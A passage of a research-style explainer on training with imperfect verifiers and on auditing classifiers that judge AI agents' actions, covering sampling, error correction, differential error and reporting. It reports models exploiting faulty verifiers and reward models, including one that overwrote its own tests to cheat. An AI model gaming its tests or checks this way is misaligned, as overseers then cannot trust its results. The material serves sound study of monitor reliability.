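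Other remedies change the verifier, the tests or the training itself. The next table gives results that Gupta and Joshi collected.

| Remedy | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a small second model about rejected answers | Correct answers that fixed rules reject | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher accuracy, for 6% more time per step |
| Retraining the judge on inputs known to mislead it | Exploitable errors in the judge | Prevented all eight collapses, but newly found inputs still misled it 9% to 31% of the time |
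| Repairing the 18 worst sets of software tests | Wrong programs that pass | Removed about half of the false acceptances |
| Reducing the advantage of answers whose internal activity resembles a known shortcut | A model that could overwrite its own tests | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and accuracy rose from 1.2% to 12.0% |

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten largely restored learning when the faulty verifier's errors had caused a plateau, but preventing a collapse required it on half the steps. In most cases, the models kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the perfect verifier's verdicts. Getting perfect verdicts on half the steps may be too expensive for tasks that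 need human experts.

If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive, and some remedies target these errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that 26% of a model's right answers had flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude. A filter that scored each step and dropped the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones. Those figures imply that it also dropped about 44% of the sound ones, which is practical only if the model can easily generate more.

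### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

The claim in Plesner and colleagues' title has spread, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes a similar one, but Plesner and colleagues' own conclusion is more cautious. When they flipped every reward in up to 20% of groups, Qwen3 8B's average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. But the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they explicitly decline to name a safe level of error. They also drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so the verifier had no persistent errors for the model to exploit.

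In their test with real judges, two language models predicted whether each program would pass its tests, and Qwen3 8B trained on the predictions. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising, much like the overoptimised reward models described earlier. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Training with the smaller judge still left the model well above its untrained score of 48.7, so whether that judge was good enough depends on the alternative. Each result comes from a single run.

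No accuracy figure separates adequate verifiers from inadequate ones. For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues found that a reward model with 75% accuracy trained a model almost as well as one with 85%, while one with 65% did much worse. In another study covered by the survey, training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made the model worse. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points, while one that accepted a single bad habit lowered it by 85.

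The claim is therefore well supported only when the model can't exploit the errors, J is clearly above zero, and the model already has some skill at the task. Even then, random errors can substantially reduce performance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a fixed training budget and a penalty for drifting from the original model, in which performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model and the amount of noise.

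The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. None trained agents on long tasks with tools. An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, found that wrong repairs passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks it sampled. Exploitable errors are therefore common in this kind of work, but nobody has measured how often agents find them during training.

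## How to design an audit of a value classifier

An audit checks a sample of a classifier's labels against gold labels to find out whether the classifier is good enough for a particular use. The use determines which errors matter, and therefore which items people should label.

| What the labels are for | Errors to measure | Items to label |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often an agent does harm | Misses and false alarms, in their real proportions | Random actions, or flagged and unflagged ones with known sampling probabilities |
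| Comparing two agents | Differences between the agents in either error rate | Actions by both agents, including many flagged ones |
| Blocking actions | Misses, weighted by the damage they do | Mostly unflagged actions |
| Picking the best of several answers | Overrated answers to the same prompt | Answers that the classifier picked |
| Rewarding an agent in training | Wrong answers that the classifier accepts | Accepted answers from several stages of training |

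Researchers who fix the required agreement in advance, as Fang and colleagues advise, also know when to stop improving the classifier. Without a target, they may keep adjusting the prompt until it fits only the test items.

When harm is rare, false positives distort a total more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. The paper's rule of thumb is to correct the measured rate once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false positive rate (5%) is more than half the measured rate (9.25%).

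### Which items should people label?

Suppose people can label 400 actions in the running example, where 5% of actions are harmful and the classifier flags 9.25%. They could label 400 random actions, or 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. The table shows roughly what each sample would contain and how precise the estimates would be.

| | 400 random actions | 200 flagged and 200 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
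| Harmful actions that the classifier caught | 18 | 97 |
| Harmful actions that the classifier missed | 2 | 1 |
| Standard error of the harm rate | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error of precision | 8.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error of sensitivity | 6.7 points | 8.6 points |

The split sample is much better than the random sample for estimating the harm rate and precision. It is slightly worse for sensitivity, because all the misses are among the unflagged actions, and it contains only 200 of those, compared with about 363 in the random sample.

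The auditor has to weight each labelled action in the split sample by the inverse of its sampling probability. Of 10,000 actions, 925 are flagged. Each labelled flagged action represents about 4.6 actions, and each labelled unflagged action about 45. Without these weights, 25% of actions would appear harmful instead of 5%, sensitivity would appear to be 99% instead of 90%, and specificity would appear to be 66% instead of 95%.

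Even with the weights, the estimated sensitivity depends on how many misses happen to be among the 200 unflagged actions. About a third of the time there are none, and the classifier appears to catch everything. One miss gives an estimate of 91%, two give 83%, and three give 77%.

Labelling more flagged actions can't show how many harmful actions the classifier missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on flagged items alone put no useful limit on the number of misses. The unflagged items could all be harmless or all be harmful, and the auditor would see the same labels either way.

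If an auditor labels n unflagged items and finds no harm, the true share of harmful ones is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 200 items that is 1.5%, or about 136 of the 9,075 unflagged actions, so the classifier's sensitivity could still be as low as 77%. To show that the classifier missed fewer than 50 harmful actions, the auditor would have to label about 530 unflagged ones and find no harm. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing items can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor.

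Reporting misses as a share of all items can hide a high miss rate. For example, an audit might show that missed harms make up at most 0.5% of all items, but if only 1% of items are harmful, the classifier could be missing half of them.

If the classifier gives a score, auditors can sample the high-scoring unflagged actions more heavily, because misses are most likely there. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 900 unflagged actions with the highest scores. Labelling 100 of those and 100 of the remaining 8,175, instead of 200 chosen at random from all unflagged actions, lowers the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 47 to 34. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a similar design with ten groups based on predicted probability. Over 1,000 repeated samples, the design reduced the spread of the estimated sensitivity from 0.034 to 0.014.

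Pinterest samples content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, which put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as sampling by views alone. A poor risk score makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, because each sampled item is weighted to account for how the sample was drawn. Relying too heavily on the score can also reduce precision. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying views by the score narrowed the intervals around the estimates by 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made them almost three times as wide as using the score itself.

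This happens because a few items with low scores get very large weights. In the example with 900 high-scoring unflagged actions, each labelled action from the other 8,175 represents 82 actions, so a single annotation mistake there would add more misses to the estimate than the classifier made. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes the same danger in its audit of a model that extracts mentions of pregnancy from police crash reports. With only 15 items from one large group, a single mislabelled report would have had a weight above 300 and dominated the false positive rate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing items into groups first and using the scores only within each group, which limits the damage from unreliable scores.

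### How many labels are enough?

The variance of the corrected score shows how many labels an audit needs. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues use a formula that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of items that only the classifier labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration items with negative and positive gold labels. Labeling items with the classifier takes little effort, so n can be large enough to bring the first term close to zero. The calibration set then determines the estimate's precision.

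Dividing by J² makes weak classifiers harder to correct precisely. If sensitivity and specificity both fall from 0.9 to 0.7, J halves from 0.8 to 0.4, which quadruples the variance. The error rates also become harder to estimate, so the same precision requires about nine times as many calibration items.

Lee and colleagues report that, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of answers, about 200 calibration items, half from each class, give a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. 200 items seems too few. The judge's false positive rate is also 30%, so the corrected score is zero and the interval can only extend upwards. Even so, their formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 100 items from each class, and getting below 0.1 takes about 180 from each. If half of the answers were correct, getting below 0.1 would take about 640 items in total.

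An unequal split between the classes can reduce the number needed. Lee and colleagues start with about ten items from each class to estimate the error rates, then aim for:

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

In the running example, this gives about seven harmless actions for each harmful one. With 400 calibration items, this split lowers the standard error of the corrected harm rate to 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for an equal split.

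An auditor doesn't know an action's true class before labelling it, so finding ten harmful actions by random sampling would take about 200 labels. Taking them from the flagged actions would be quicker, but the classifier has already caught all of those, so its sensitivity would appear perfect. The rule is therefore most useful when the auditor has another source of typical harmful cases, such as incident reports. Otherwise, the weighted sample of flagged and unflagged actions is better, since its standard error is only 0.6 points with the same number of labels.

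*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb for smaller studies, based on simulations. Researchers should collect at least 30 random human labels for each system they compare, and never fewer than 15. If every system answers the same questions, people should label the same questions for all of them. The squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4, and the judge isn't worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge's scores makes the human labels about as informative as 1.5 times as many human labels alone.

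Arawjo also insists on correcting a judge's scores, however well the judge agrees with people. In one test, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. Their agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard (a weighted κ of 0.66), but their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters' scores for all the same essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the models' scores no longer differed significantly between topics (p = 0.31).

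In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected judges produced false findings most often when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because these judges make few random errors, so even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant.

Thirty labels can be enough to compare average ratings, but they are too few to study rare harms. In the running example, a random sample of 30 actions contains no harmful ones about a fifth of the time. Perfect agreement between the judge and the labels is also misleading in a sample this small, because the correction is then computed as if the judge made no errors. Arawjo suggests adding one made-up false positive and one made-up miss for each system, and disclosing that they were added.

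### Does the error depend on which agent acted?

Gold labels also let an auditor test for differential error. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* recommends comparing two models that predict the classifier's label, one from the gold label alone and one that also uses the variables in the analysis, such as which agent acted. If the second model predicts significantly better, the error is differential. When the classifier's label is an explanatory variable in the analysis, the second model should include the outcome, such as whether the user complained. If the auditor sampled flagged and unflagged actions at different rates, both models need sampling weights.

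A test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. In the earlier example where the safer agent looked worse, the classifier's specificity was 0.95 for agent A and 0.92 for agent B. With random samples, an auditor would need about 1,050 harmless actions from each agent for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 200 from each, the chance would be less than 25%.

Labelling flagged actions requires far fewer labels because every false alarm is among them. Suppose the classifier has run on a very large number of actions, and people label 200 flagged ones from each agent. False alarms make up about 4.8% of A's actions and 7.7% of B's. The standard error of that difference is about 0.5 percentage points, so the auditor would almost certainly detect the difference.

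Errors can also become differential when a classifier influences the behaviour it measures. For example, some forums moderate with the same toxicity classifier that researchers use to study toxicity. The extreme case is an agent whose guardrail also measures its safety. The guardrail blocks every action it considers harmful, so the remaining actions are all harmless by its own labels. In the running example, 50 of the 9,075 actions that go ahead are harmful, but the measured rate of harm is zero. Only a different classifier or human labels could reveal those 50 actions.

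### Changing one irrelevant feature

The test for differential error shows that errors vary between agents, but not why. To find a cause, an auditor can change one irrelevant feature, as in the earlier tests that added markdown to an answer. These tests don't need gold labels as long as the change leaves the true label the same.

Suppose an auditor takes 200 harmless commands containing the word "kill" and rewrites each one without it. The classifier flags 31 of the originals and 20 of the rewritten versions. It flags 14 commands only with the word and 3 only without it. If the word had no effect, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. If the auditor instead treated the originals and the rewritten versions as two separate samples, the difference would not be statistically significant.

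The auditor should also run some inputs twice to see how often labels change at random, and ask people to confirm that the rewritten commands mean the same thing. The feature's effect on a comparison depends on how often it occurs. In this example, the word adds 5.5 percentage points to the false positive rate, so if it appears in 60% of B's harmless actions and 10% of A's, it adds about 2.75 points to the gap between their false positive rates.

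Paired tests find only the problems the auditor thinks of. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive limits on how often reworded harmful items escape detection, but these limits apply only to the rewording method the auditor specified beforehand.

### When the gold labels are wrong

At least two people should label each item independently, without seeing the classifier's label or knowing which agent acted. Even rare human mistakes can distort an audit of rare harms. Suppose annotators wrongly call 2% of harmless actions harmful and make no other mistakes. In the running example, this adds 190 actions to the 500 that are truly harmful. If these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier leaves about 180 of the 190 actions unflagged, and these look like misses. Its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 67%.

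Rechecking the apparent misses would catch most of these mistakes. But if people recheck only the items where they disagreed with the classifier, they never find the mistakes they share with it, and the classifier looks better than it is. They should also recheck a random sample of the items where they agreed.

Mistakes that annotators share with the classifier are the most serious problem because no correction removes them. Suppose annotators also treat the word "kill" as a sign of harm, and so agree with 285 of the classifier's 475 false alarms. The classifier's precision then appears to be 79% instead of 49%, and the corrected harm rate is 7.85% instead of 5%. High agreement among annotators doesn't rule this out, because they may all make the same mistake.

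Some ways of saving labeling work make the gold labels more likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes. Fang and colleagues describe having a strong language model draft the gold labels and people verify them. They suggest using a different model from the one being tested, but different models often make the same mistakes, and people may accept a plausible draft too readily. For an agent's actions, it is safer to give annotators evidence that the classifier didn't have, such as a list of the files the agent actually deleted.

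An auditor can allow for harm that annotators miss. In the earlier example, finding no harm in 200 unflagged actions meant that at most 1.5% were harmful. If annotators are known to catch at least 80% of harmful actions, the limit rises to 1.5%/0.8, or about 1.9%.

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have substantive differences, such as different standards for what counts as harm. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models to label concepts on which experts disagree for substantive reasons. To find out whether a disagreement is substantive, annotators can discuss it after labelling alone and correct anything they overlooked. If they still disagree about what counts as harm, the auditor should keep both labels and report the results under each standard. In the database study described earlier, annotators disagreed about 31 of 200 episodes.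 Counting all of these as harmful rather than harmless would raise the harm rate by 15.5 percentage points, which is more than the sampling error in 200 episodes.

At Pinterest, experts typically find that the classifier's false alarms are borderline cases. The company still counts them as errors because the metric follows the written policy, but it also uses ambiguous cases to clarify that policy.

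### When does an audit expire?

An audit applies to one version of a classifier on one kind of data. A new model, prompt or threshold can change both error rates, so it calls for a new audit. When Dobi and colleagues compared several leading models on the same policies, the models' sensitivity differed by more than ten percentage points. A company can also change a model it hosts without telling users. To detect this, an evaluator can regularly run the classifier on a fixed set of items and check whether more labels change than usual.

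A fixed set contains only old actions, so it can't reveal a change in the agent. If the agent gets a new model, tools or instructions, the auditor needs a new random sample of its actions. If the agent trains on the classifier's verdicts, the error rates can shift during training, so the auditor has to keep sampling. If the definition of harm changes, the auditor also has to relabel the gold items. If only the frequency of harm has changed, the old sensitivity and specificity may still hold, but the old precision doesn't.

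Once a developer has used an audit to improve a classifier, that audit is no longer a valid test of the improved version. If the developer reads the misses and rewrites the prompt to catch them, the new prompt will do better on those items than on others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even knowing whether the classifier passed can influence the redesign. The developer can use the old labels for development, but needs new ones to test the revised classifier.

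Between full audits, Pinterest sends a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers. If the measured rate of violations suddenly changes, the team accepts the change as real only after it reruns the classifier on the same items and experts review the flagged items that affect the estimate most.

### What to report

An audit report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculations and judge whether the results apply to their own case:

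- The decision that the labels serve, the definition of harm, and the largest error that would leave the decision unchanged.
- The exact version of the classifier, with its prompt, settings and threshold, and the dates of the data.
- How the auditor chose the items, with the sampling probabilities and the largest weight.
- Weighted and unweighted counts of correct and incorrect labels for each agent or group, with intervals for sensitivity and specificity.
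- Who labelled the items, what they could see, how often they disagreed before any discussion, and how they settled disputes.
- The results of tests for differential error and paired tests, including those that found nothing.
- Estimates before and after correction, with the method of correction.
- Which labels the developer used to build or adjust the classifier, and which changes would require a new audit.
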